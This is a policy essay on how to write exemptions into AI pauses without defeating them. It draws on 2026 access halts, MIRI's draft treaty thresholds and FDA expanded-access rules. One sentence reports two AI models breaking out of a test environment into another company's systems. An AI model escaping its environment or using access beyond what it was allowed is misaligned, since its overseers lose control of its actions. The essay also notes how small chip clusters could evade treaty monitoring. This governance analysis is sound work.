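# How to write exemptions into a pause on AI without defeating it

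## What an AI pause stops, and who asks to be excepted

An AI pause is a halt or limit on building or releasing AI systems. A government can order one, states or companies can agree to one, or a single company can adopt its own. Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023, but in 2026 companies and the US government began to halt particular activities, and people began to ask for exceptions.

The exception a group needs depends on the kind of pause. A development pause halts or limits the training of more capable AI systems, or the research that leads to them. A deployment pause halts or limits the release or use of systems that already exist. A hospital that reads scans with an existing model could keep using it under a development pause, but may suddenly lose it under a deployment pause. A laboratory that hopes a more powerful model will find new drugs would instead need an exception from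 a development pause.

### Halts and near-halts in 2026

The clearest case of a binding halt began on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign staff, so the company switched both models off for every customer (Anthropic, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed off (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were over 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI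 models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and access to Fable 5 returned worldwide. This was a deployment pause with an exemption, and it lasted less than three weeks.

On 28 July staff of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 by the time the blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The signers wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating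 AI research, after which AI's abilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Society might then want more time, they argued, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together.

The workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The timing is still significant, because OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

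Anthropic went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing it and set out what Anthropic was doing on its own. The company has delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the early stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.) Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and to improve its alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what people intend). The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that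 no security incident prompted the delay.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones, until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests. It will also try a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research meant to improve future models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, compares this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to require.

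The six-week delay applies to pretraining, while the pause on release lasts until the classifiers are good enough, however long that takes. Press reports have confused the two. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. The difference matters when writing an exemption, because a security firm that wants a finished model needs an exception from the release pause, and an exception from the pretraining delay would not help it.

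None of the November steps binds any other company, and Anthropic can change its own. It made a similar change on 24 February 2026, when it substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety commitments. The earlier version had promised to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic mainly justified the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed. The exemption terms of a voluntary pause are weak, since the company can exempt itself by rewriting the pause.

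Some critics think the measures hardly count as a pause. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that the offer of 14 days nearly left him speechless.

### The fullest proposal for a long halt

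The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted an agreement to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China maintain the halt for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, possibly decades. Members would ban training runs above a certain size, monitor smaller ones, track down the world's AI chips and keep any large group of them in monitored facilities. They would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. Without this ban, a limit on computing power would slowly stop working, because better methods let developers reach the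 same ability with less of it every year.

Scher and colleagues aim these restrictions at development. People could go on using current AI systems, and the draft explicitly exempts narrow systems such as self-driving cars. They say this leniency about use works only if the halt comes before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by being run. After that, governments would have to control use as well as training. The June order and Anthropic's release pause are both based on a milder version of that worry, that someone could misuse a finished model.

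The draft is not binding. Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist, and offer it as something for governments to build towards. Of the four cases here, only the June order had legal force, and it is no longer in effect.

### The people who ask

The claims on behalf of medicine are the most moving. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He was arguing about how fast to build AI, not applying for an exemption, but a patient group or drug company would make the same case. Some of these applicants would want to use an existing model, while others would want someone to train a better one, which is a much larger request during a development pause.

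Cyber defenders have already received an exception. Mythos 5 is very good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. When the Commerce Department eased its order, Anthropic described the first users to get the model back as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". The argument for putting them first is that attackers may get similar tools elsewhere, and a halt that only law-abiding firms observe would leave those firms exposed.

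Safety researchers can argue that they are the reason for having a pause. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause proposals on the grounds that nobody could say what to do with the extra time, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Amodei thinks today's models are an almost endless source of such lessons. That implies researchers need access to strong models during a pause. It is much less clear whether they also need to train stronger ones. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because the more capable systems that might solve the safety problem are also more dangerous.

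Governments also ask for exemptions for themselves. The June list included federal agencies as well as private companies. In treaties, the same claim takes the form of a right to withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that any agreement let its members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, such as if a country outside it suddenly gains the chips to catch up.

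The last group, people who already use the AI being paused, is the least organised and probably the largest. In June an order forced Anthropic to cut customers off abruptly from its newer models, with no allowance for work in progress. Customers kept access to the older models, which reduced the disruption.

### Whether to have exceptions at all

An exemption is permission, on stated conditions, to do something the pause would otherwise forbid. It differs from a scope limit, which leaves an activity outside the pause so that nobody has to ask. Under the MIRI draft, a company building self-driving cars would be outside the halt, whereas the firms that got Mythos 5 back in June had permission, and the government decided who received it.

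One reason to grant exemptions is that a pause also stops useful work. Scher and colleagues concede that their halt would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, and if some of those would have been medical, people would die who might have lived. Another reason is that a rigid rule may not last. Finke argues that members are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little freedom, and that this matters most where little beyond reputation holds them to it. This argument is based on how treaties usually work, and nobody has tested it on AI. The June order is a small practical illustration, though. The government made no exception even for Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a ban on some users became a ban on all of them, including American defenders. Within two weeks, officials were under pressure and making exceptions they had not planned.

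However, a pause may stop very little if too much work continues during it. Anthropic's pretraining delay has no formal exemptions, but the company's research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland's group would rather halt AI research altogether and then negotiate with China. The estimate comes from a model that Lifland thinks slightly understates the delay, but even two or three times the estimated setback would be small for a six-week delay.

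Exemptions also tend to grow. In exception creep, an exemption gradually widens until it covers much of what the rule was meant to stop. A permit for "medical AI" might begin with a tool that reads X-rays and end with a general model that answers medical questions among many others. Developers have a financial incentive to widen exemptions in this way. Finke warns that developers with a stake in ending an agreement would work hard to meet its conditions for relaxation, whatever the purpose of those conditions, and there is no reason to expect them to treat the conditions of an exemption differently.

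Exemptions can also lead to favouritism. Nolan's July report describes the Trump administration as restricting and selectively releasing advanced models with few rules or transparency. An approved firm has an advantage over an unapproved rival, and without published criteria neither can tell why they were treated differently.

The weight of these objections depends on what the pause is for. If the aim is to reduce a harm that grows with the number of users, such as fraud, a few well-chosen exemptions add a little harm and may do a lot of good. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a disaster that, in their view, must not happen even once. For them, whether any single exemption could lead to that disaster matters more than how many there are, and an exemption for training a powerful general model would be hard to justify even for the sickest patients. Much of the disagreement over exemptions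 comes from this older disagreement about what danger AI poses.

### Why medicine is the comparison

US drug regulators have granted exceptions to a ban for decades, while AI regulators have almost no record of doing so. American law forbids a company to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, so the starting point is a ban, as it would be under an AI pause. Sick people have always had strong reasons to want a way around that ban. Three ways now exist, and they differ in who has to agree.

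Expanded access is the oldest such exemption. A doctor requests an unapproved drug for a seriously ill patient who cannot get it through a clinical trial, and both the manufacturer and the FDA must consent.

Right-to-try laws let patients with life-threatening illnesses who have run out of approved treatments get experimental drugs without the FDA's permission, if the manufacturer agrees. Colorado passed the first in 2014, and Congress passed a federal version in 2018.

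Emergency use authorization (EUA) can cover whole populations. Once the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies it, the FDA may allow an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, on weaker evidence than it normally requires. Most Americans know it from the first COVID-19 vaccines.

Medical exemptions are a poor guide to how much risk an AI exemption should carry. A patient who takes an untested drug mostly risks their own life, and has agreed to do so. If someone steals a powerful model from an exempted user, or an exempted user turns it against others, the people harmed never agreed to the risk. The medical record is still a good source on how gatekeepers, the people or bodies whose consent an exemption requires, behave over many years.

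## Drawing the edge of the pause before writing exceptions

The wording of a pause largely determines how many exemptions it will need. The June order was so broad that officials soon had to make exceptions for American firms. The definition of AI in the MIRI draft may also be too broad, as Scher and colleagues admit. It covers any computational system that does tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that takes actions, which might include spellcheckers. A definition limited to machine learning would be too narrow, because researchers might pursue superintelligence by some other method.

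A development pause can leave things out in four main ways. It can allow training runs below a computing threshold, list allowed purposes such as medical diagnosis, list approved training methods, or let officials decide each case. A threshold or a list can work as a scope limit, because developers can check for themselves whether they need permission. Case-by-case decisions are exemptions, and someone has to grant them. A deployment pause has no training run to measure, so its drafters have to set its limits mostly by who uses the AI and for what.

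### The lines in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues use all four. They measure training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training would be illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run in advance, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only approved methods. Below 10²², developers would not need permission or have to tell anyone.

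A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments could not stop people from using those models, but might be able to stop them from making large changes to them.

Chips do arithmetic faster at lower precision, and a developer might try to count each low-precision operation as less than a full one. The definitions from Scher and colleagues would prevent this by counting either the actual number of operations or the equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. However, their limits apply to each run separately, so a drafter who borrows them should add that successive runs on the same model count together.

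MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen is also the most chips that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so a lab with a slightly larger cluster would come under the hardware rules even if all its training runs were small enough to be unrestricted.

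These thresholds are much lower than the ones lawmakers have used, which mostly trigger reporting and similar duties rather than bans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order, alongside treaty proposals that range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. The proposals vary this much partly because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would take, as MIRI acknowledges. MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP beforehand.

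One company can have work on both sides of these lines. A self-driving car firm's research would be outside the halt, because Article VIII permits and encourages work on specific applications that does not advance general abilities. Its training runs below 10²² FLOP would also be outside. Larger runs would depend on Article IV, under which the treaty's technical body "may authorize specific carveouts" for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other activities that the body's head considers safe. A carve-out could allow a run above 10²⁴ under supervision, or make approval the default for a run between the two thresholds. Both would be exemptions, which the United States or China could veto.

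Mistakes about these lines could be serious, because under Article II the members would assume that any unauthorised development beyond the limits was aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. That is a good reason to prefer lines that developers can check for themselves.

### How far a fixed line drifts

The computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls as methods improve, by about threefold a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10²² FLOP can do what takes 10²² × *r*ᵗ FLOP today. That equals 10²⁴ FLOP when *r*ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln *r*. With *r* = 3, *t* is 4.605 / 1.099, or about 4.2 years. By then anyone could train, without permission or notice, a model as capable as those at the edge of the ban when it began.

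The threefold estimate is probably too low. It comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pretraining. Scher, the draft's first-named author, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. For each of a series of benchmark scores, Scher tracked the least computing any model had used to reach that score. This minimum fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how Scher averaged the results. Scher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A commenter objected that the method was unreliable and that developers may have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, but agreed that threefold was too low.

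In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who had worked on some of the earlier estimates gave an estimate of about tenfold, with a range of 2 to 50, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". The table applies the formula to these rates.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Source of the rate | Time until a free run matches today's 10²⁴ | Drift over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
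| 2-fold | Low end of both ranges | 6.6 years | 8-fold |
| 3-fold | Cited by Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 27-fold |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| 20-fold | Scher, best guess | 1.5 years | 8,000-fold |

These rates assume that research carries on as usual. If the draft's ban on research worked, the capability attainable below the line would grow more slowly, but some growth would happen before the pause started. When MIRI explained its thresholds in November 2025, it imagined an agreement coming into force one to two years later. At 20-fold a year, a one-year wait would let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP do what took 2 × 10²⁵ when MIRI chose the number.

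A small run, though, may not benefit from progress as much as a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes algorithms whose advantage grows with the amount of training. The Epoch AI post reports measurements in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A yearly rate based on large models could therefore overstate how quickly free runs improve.

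Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can take far less computation than training it from raw data. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and needed only 3% of the training computation. Under MIRI's draft, people could train new models on the outputs of existing ones, including those far above the ban line. The draft counts only the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so the computation the older model used to produce the data would not count. A drafter could add it to the total, but nobody would be checking runs that developers claimed were under 10²².

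### Who may move the line

A threshold in FLOP therefore has to come down on a schedule, and someone needs the power to lower it. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and its Director-General could change them at once if waiting posed a security risk. An emergency change would expire after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

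Scher and colleagues like this arrangement because it makes the thresholds hard to relax under short-term pressure, but it also makes them hard to tighten. If the two governments disagree, the old thresholds return, and these become more permissive every year. The draft also provides for a review conference every three years, which is too seldom to keep up with the drift. To keep the drift within tenfold, the council would have to revise the thresholds about every two years if the computing needed falls threefold a year, and every nine months if it falls 20-fold. A safer default would lower the thresholds by a stated factor each year unless both governments vote to hold them. Tests of newly trained models, which the technical body could require under Article XIII, would show whether the factor was right.

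The threshold cannot keep falling forever, however. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares ways of enforcing such agreements as the threshold falls. More people become able to break the rule, so enforcement costs more, and small data centres become hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, while controls on new chips and on sites inspectors already know about would still work at lower thresholds.

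Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find, but their own limit is 16 chips. One commenter on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds thought superintelligence might be possible with 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 27 hours on a single H100, and argued that no plan should depend on enforcing a limit that low.

### Approved methods

The other response to drift is to control how developers train. Under MIRI's draft, runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on a list that the technical body keeps. The list would cover model designs, training algorithms, and ways of choosing and generating data, but not prompting or anything else that leaves a trained model unchanged. MIRI expects it to contain methods that existed before the agreement. A developer could train a model with 10²³ FLOP using an old method, but not a better one discovered during the halt. Inspectors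 would treat an unfamiliar technique as evidence of banned research.

Supervision takes a lot of work because somebody has to read the code and data for every run. The draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve each run, so developers would be showing their methods to officials of a rival power. Scher and colleagues would let staff study the data on site, log who looked at what, and forbid inspectors to take any data away. The technical body would also have to approve in advance any small changes a developer wanted to make during training.

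A list like this also keeps out good new methods, including ones that would make models safer, until officials add them. It has no practical effect below 10²² because nobody checks the code there. Data may be the hardest part to control. The Epoch AI post argues that most recent progress may come from better data, not new algorithms. Officials can approve "filtering out poor-quality text" as a technique, but two developers who use it may get very different models.

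### Drawing the line by purpose

Most applicants for an exemption would describe what they want to do, not how many FLOP they need, so a line based on purpose is the easiest kind to explain to the public. MIRI's draft leaves research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and several other applications unrestricted.

General-purpose models are hard to classify by purpose. A model that can discuss a scan with a doctor can probably also write code, and a company could honestly train it for hospitals and later sell it to programmers. "Scientific discovery", also on the draft's list, is a particularly risky category because a model that was good at science in general might be good at AI research, and Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before a system can automate it.

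The draft deals with this by exempting research on an application only if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities, so the real limit is on ability. It has no test for this condition and leaves the technical body's research division to interpret it. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to distinguish benign from dangerous AI work when checking whether countries are complying.

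A defender of purpose-based lines can reply that inspectors can check the training data instead of relying on the applicant's word. A model trained from scratch on X-rays and their diagnoses has had no chance to learn programming. The draft already allows for this check, because Article IV would require a developer to give the technical body all the training code and data before starting a supervised run. The developer can also give the model an interface that accepts only a scan and returns only a list of findings.

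This reply is convincing for a small model trained from scratch, but much less so for one built on a general model. An inspector who looked only at the new training data would see only X-rays, even though the underlying model could still write code. The rule would also have to cover the starting model and require testing the finished one for abilities it should not have. A narrow interface is easier to check than training data but also easier to remove, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without it. An X-ray reader could meet these conditions. A better general model for chemistry probably could not, so a drug company that wanted one would need an individual exemption.

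A drafter could name the dangerous activity instead of listing safe purposes. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. Hospitals and most other users would be unaffected, and no one would have to list them as exempt. But this approach would also permit anything the drafter failed to name, and someone would still have to find out what a company's internal AI systems were working on.

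### Deciding case by case

Individual decisions can cover situations that no threshold or list anticipated. They also suffer least from drift, because officials can consider what a particular run is likely to produce with current methods. But they take the most resources per run and depend heavily on the officials' judgment and independence. Under MIRI's draft, every run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors. Either could refuse or demand changes, so a hospital's project could stall because of an unrelated trade dispute.

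The carve-outs would help by making approval the default for whole classes of work, such as medical technology. But the draft sets no deadline for the inspectors, so they could still block a run by not answering. A drafter who copies the presumption of approval should also set a date when it takes effect.

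## Deciding who qualifies

Officials who decide exemptions case by case need criteria, and applicants need to know them. The Commerce Department offered little public explanation of how it chose the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that under that summer's vetting of AI models, "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release".

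The FDA had a similar problem when, for years, it let individual patients have unapproved drugs without written criteria. Critics said the results were inconsistent and favoured certain groups of patients. In response, Congress wrote criteria into law in 1997. The FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009) added detailed rules that still govern expanded access.

### The conditions for expanded access

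Four conditions apply to every request, under section 312.305 of the federal drug regulations (in the eCFR, the government's online edition). The FDA must find that:

- the patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease or condition;
- there is no comparable or satisfactory alternative therapy;
- the potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable given the disease;
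- supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could lead to its approval for that use, or otherwise hold back its development.

The last condition protects people other than the patient, because later patients lose out if a trial cannot finish.

The regulations then divide requests by size and require more evidence when more patients are involved. Drug companies normally test a drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 consists of large trials meant to support approval.

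For one patient (section 312.310), the doctor must also judge that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease, and the FDA must find that the patient cannot get the drug through an existing trial or programme. The rules don't set a minimum level of evidence. For someone close to death, the FDA would ordinarily expect a completed phase 1 trial at a similar dose and some early sign that the drug might work. It can agree to a request without any human data, but thinks this should be extremely rare.

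Giving a drug to an intermediate-size group (section 312.315) requires enough evidence of safety to justify a clinical trial of about the same size, and at least preliminary clinical evidence that the drug works or has a plausible effect on the body. No fixed number separates this group from wide use. According to the FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026), any number above one might be reasonable, and a drug that nobody is developing for the disease generally stays in the intermediate category however many patients take it.

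Wide treatment use (section 312.320) often involves more than 1,000 patients. The drug must be in a controlled trial designed to support approval, or all its trials must be complete, and the company must be actively seeking approval. For a serious disease, the FDA normally wants phase 3 data, though compelling phase 2 data may be enough. If the disease is immediately life-threatening, the evidence as a whole need only give a reasonable basis to think that the drug may work and will not expose patients to an unreasonable and significant risk.

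An applicant could try to avoid the higher standard of evidence for groups by filing many single-patient requests. When the FDA receives many similar requests, it may ask the company to combine them into a group programme, which has to meet that standard.

Small trials miss rare dangers, so the FDA wants more evidence before more people take a drug. If a drug seriously harms one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* patients is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 patients and 95% for 3,000. A company that went straight from a trial of 100 people to a programme of 3,000 would probably harm about three patients before anyone knew of the danger.

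The FDA also requires less evidence as the disease gets worse. It justifies this by saying that patients in greater peril are willing to take greater risks, which is an argument from consent. Some commenters on the rule thought it too generous. One pointed out that doctors had given bone marrow transplants to about 30,000 women with advanced breast cancer before anyone established that the treatment did more harm than good. The agency accepted that some patients would be harmed but believed that more would benefit, and it declined to set a minimum amount of data for all cases.

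### Right to try and emergency authorization

The federal Right to Try Act of 2018 and emergency use authorization each have their own eligibility rules, which the table compares with those for expanded access. The Right to Try rules are in the U.S. Code's *Investigational drugs for use by eligible patients*. The emergency use rules are in section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, codified as *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*.

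| | Expanded access | Right to Try Act | Emergency use authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Serious or immediately life-threatening disease | Life-threatening disease | A declared emergency or threat, involving an agent that can cause a serious or life-threatening disease |
| Alternatives | No comparable or satisfactory therapy | Patient has exhausted approved treatments | No adequate, approved and available alternative |
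| Evidence | Rises with the number of patients | Completed phase 1 trial, and the drug is in a trial meant to support approval or the company has applied for approval | Reasonable to believe that the product may be effective |
| Benefit and risk | FDA must find that potential benefit justifies potential risk | No official weighs them | Known and potential benefits must outweigh known and potential risks |
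| Trials | Must not interfere with them | Patient must be unable to join one | Not among the criteria |
| Consent | Informed consent, with narrow exceptions | Written informed consent | People should learn that they may refuse, as far as practicable |

The Right to Try Act relies mostly on facts that someone can check, and nobody in government judges whether trying the drug is a good idea. The drug must have completed phase 1, and the FDA must not have approved it for any use. A doctor certifies that the patient has run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial, and the patient consents.

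The Right to Try Act is in some ways stricter than expanded access. It excludes drugs with no human data, drugs their makers have abandoned, and approved drugs that have left the market, all of which expanded access can cover. A drafter who wants few judgment calls has to accept fixed exclusions like these.

Emergency authorization applies to a product and a population. Recipients do not have to be ill, which is how it could cover vaccines for healthy adults. Officials must still find that the benefits outweigh the risks, but they do so once for everyone in the authorized group.

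### Words that narrow and words that stretch

Eligibility under both expanded access and the Right to Try Act depends on how dangerous the disease is, but the definitions differ. For expanded access, "immediately life-threatening" means that death is reasonably likely within months, or that premature death is likely without early treatment. The Right to Try Act's definition of "life-threatening" has no time limit. It covers diseases likely to cause death unless something interrupts their course, and potentially fatal diseases for which trials measure survival.

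In *Examining Patient Access to Investigational Drugs*, Gottlieb (2017), then the FDA's commissioner, warned Congress that the term "life-threatening" would cover chronic illnesses that ordinary treatment controls. He proposed "terminal illness" instead, meaning that death is reasonably likely within months. Congress kept "life-threatening", but the requirement that patients exhaust approved treatments excludes many of the patients "terminal illness" would have excluded. Untreated diabetes can kill, for example, but a patient whose insulin works has not exhausted approved treatments.

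"Serious" can be read even more broadly. The FDA defines it by a substantial effect on daily life and treats it as a matter of clinical judgment. In 2009 it acknowledged that people would interpret the definition differently, and said it would be flexible so that the definition did not block access that seemed desirable. It gave the hypothetical example of an experimental vaccine for laboratory workers who had been exposed to a deadly pathogen but were not yet ill. The patient does not have to be seriously ill at the time, as long as the disease itself is serious.

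What counts as an alternative also depends on who is judging. A cancer patient told the FDA that an approved therapy might leave someone too sick to survive the next one. The agency agreed that toxicity matters, and said it would weigh a new drug's milder side effects against the better evidence that the approved drug works. Under the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), an approved product may count as "unavailable" in an emergency if supplies cannot meet the whole need, and as "inadequate" if it comes only as a tablet and some patients cannot swallow pills.

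The emergency statute has the loosest wording. Officials need only find it "reasonable to believe" that a product "may be effective", whereas full approval requires substantial evidence from clinical trials. Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021) call the emergency threshold low and flexible, and the kinds of evidence behind the more than 400 COVID-19 authorizations of the first thirteen months varied as a result.

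Some flexibility in wording is useful because no drafter can foresee every disease. But flexible terms such as "urgent medical need" or "critical infrastructure" in an AI exemption would give power to whoever interprets them. The FDA's "matter of months" suggests tightening such terms by specifying an outcome and a time. A drafter could require the applicant to show that, without the model, identifiable people are likely to die, suffer lasting harm or lose an essential service within a year. Officials would still need to use judgment, but they could ask who would be harmed, how and when.

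### How an AI model differs from a drug

The conditions on need and alternatives apply fairly well to AI, but the condition on benefit and risk does not, because it depends on facts about medicines that are not true of AI models.

If a hospital uses a paused AI model, its patients can consent to some of the risk, such as a wrong diagnosis, much as they could with an untested drug. But an attacker might get into the model through the hospital's account and use it to harm strangers, and the patients can't consent on their behalf.

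Expanded access can put people other than the patient at risk by slowing a trial they are waiting for, which is why the fourth condition exists. But this risk is small compared with what a powerful model might do in the wrong hands.

Models are also easier to copy than drugs. A patient uses up a dose, and if the FDA halts a programme, the company can stop shipping. A model's weights are a file, so anyone with a copy can make more, and nobody can be sure of getting them all back. The risk depends heavily on where the weights are. If users send their questions to the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access, but a user who holds the weights may keep the model after the exemption ends.

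A general model, unlike a cancer drug, can serve many purposes besides the one on the application, and applicants may describe their requests in whatever way suits them. The FDA has faced this problem with companies that propose to give a drug to many people and call it a safety study. If the plan lacks systematic data collection and a design that could settle a safety question, the agency generally treats it as widespread treatment use. AI officials could likewise judge a request by what the applicant would be able to do with the model.

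In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell consider whether governments could license the most advanced models as they license drugs, and find that the approach fits AI poorly in several ways. The product is difficult to define, the risks may spread from one person to others, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. These problems affect exemptions as well as approvals. A drug is the same substance in every patient, but a model can change greatly when someone trains it further or connects it to the internet. An exemption therefore has to name the version of the model and the tools that go with it, much as a request for expanded access to a drug has to state the dose and the length of treatment.

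These differences undermine the FDA's two reasons for accepting thinner evidence. The agency relaxes its standard for one patient partly because the worst outcome is one death. A single copy of a dangerous model could cause far more harm, so having only one user is a weak reason to relax the standard. The number of approved organisations still matters, because a small risk at each adds up quickly when one failure is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 1% chance of letting an attacker in. With 100 organisations, about as many as were on the June list, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, assuming the failures are independent.

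The FDA's other reason is that desperate patients accept more risk. By the same reasoning, officials considering an AI exemption can accept weaker evidence that a model will help patients who have no other hope. They should not relax the evidence required for the model's security, because the people who depend on that security are not the ones in desperate need.

For a drug, the condition about interference protects the trials that will show whether the ban on selling it should end. In an AI pause, it would protect whatever the pause is meant to achieve. If the aim is to slow the automation of AI research, an exempted user should not use the model for that research, which is the restriction Anthropic plans to place on itself during its waiting period. If the aim is to keep a model private until its misuse filters improve, the exemption should not remove the company's reason to improve them.

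### Three further tests

An AI exemption therefore needs some tests that the medical rules either lack or leave to a doctor's judgment.

**Who bears the risk?** The applicant should list the risks to people who have agreed to use the model separately from the risks to everyone else. Informed consent can address the first set of risks. For the second, a drafter could require that the exemption not make everyone else noticeably less safe than they are with the models already on sale.

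Officials could compare the lives an exemption would save with the lives it might end, which is reasonable when both numbers are known. An economist might favor this because governments often impose risks on people without their consent, by building roads for instance. With AI, the benefit to a hospital's patients may be fairly clear, but the risk to outsiders is a guess, and an applicant has every reason to guess low. A ceiling on that risk is harder to argue away, though officials would still have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of what the model can do and of how well the applicant protects it.

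The test should also count benefits to outsiders. Cyber defenders who repair widely used software protect strangers too, so exempting them may reduce the overall risk to outsiders. A company that wants the model to write advertisements can't claim this benefit.

**Would an already released model do?** This is the medical condition about alternatives, but AI officials can often check it by experiment, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both drugs and then go back and choose. Officials can run a sample of the applicant's real work on the best model still on sale and compare the results with the paused model's. For many of the customers who lost Fable 5 in June, the older Claude models were probably good enough.

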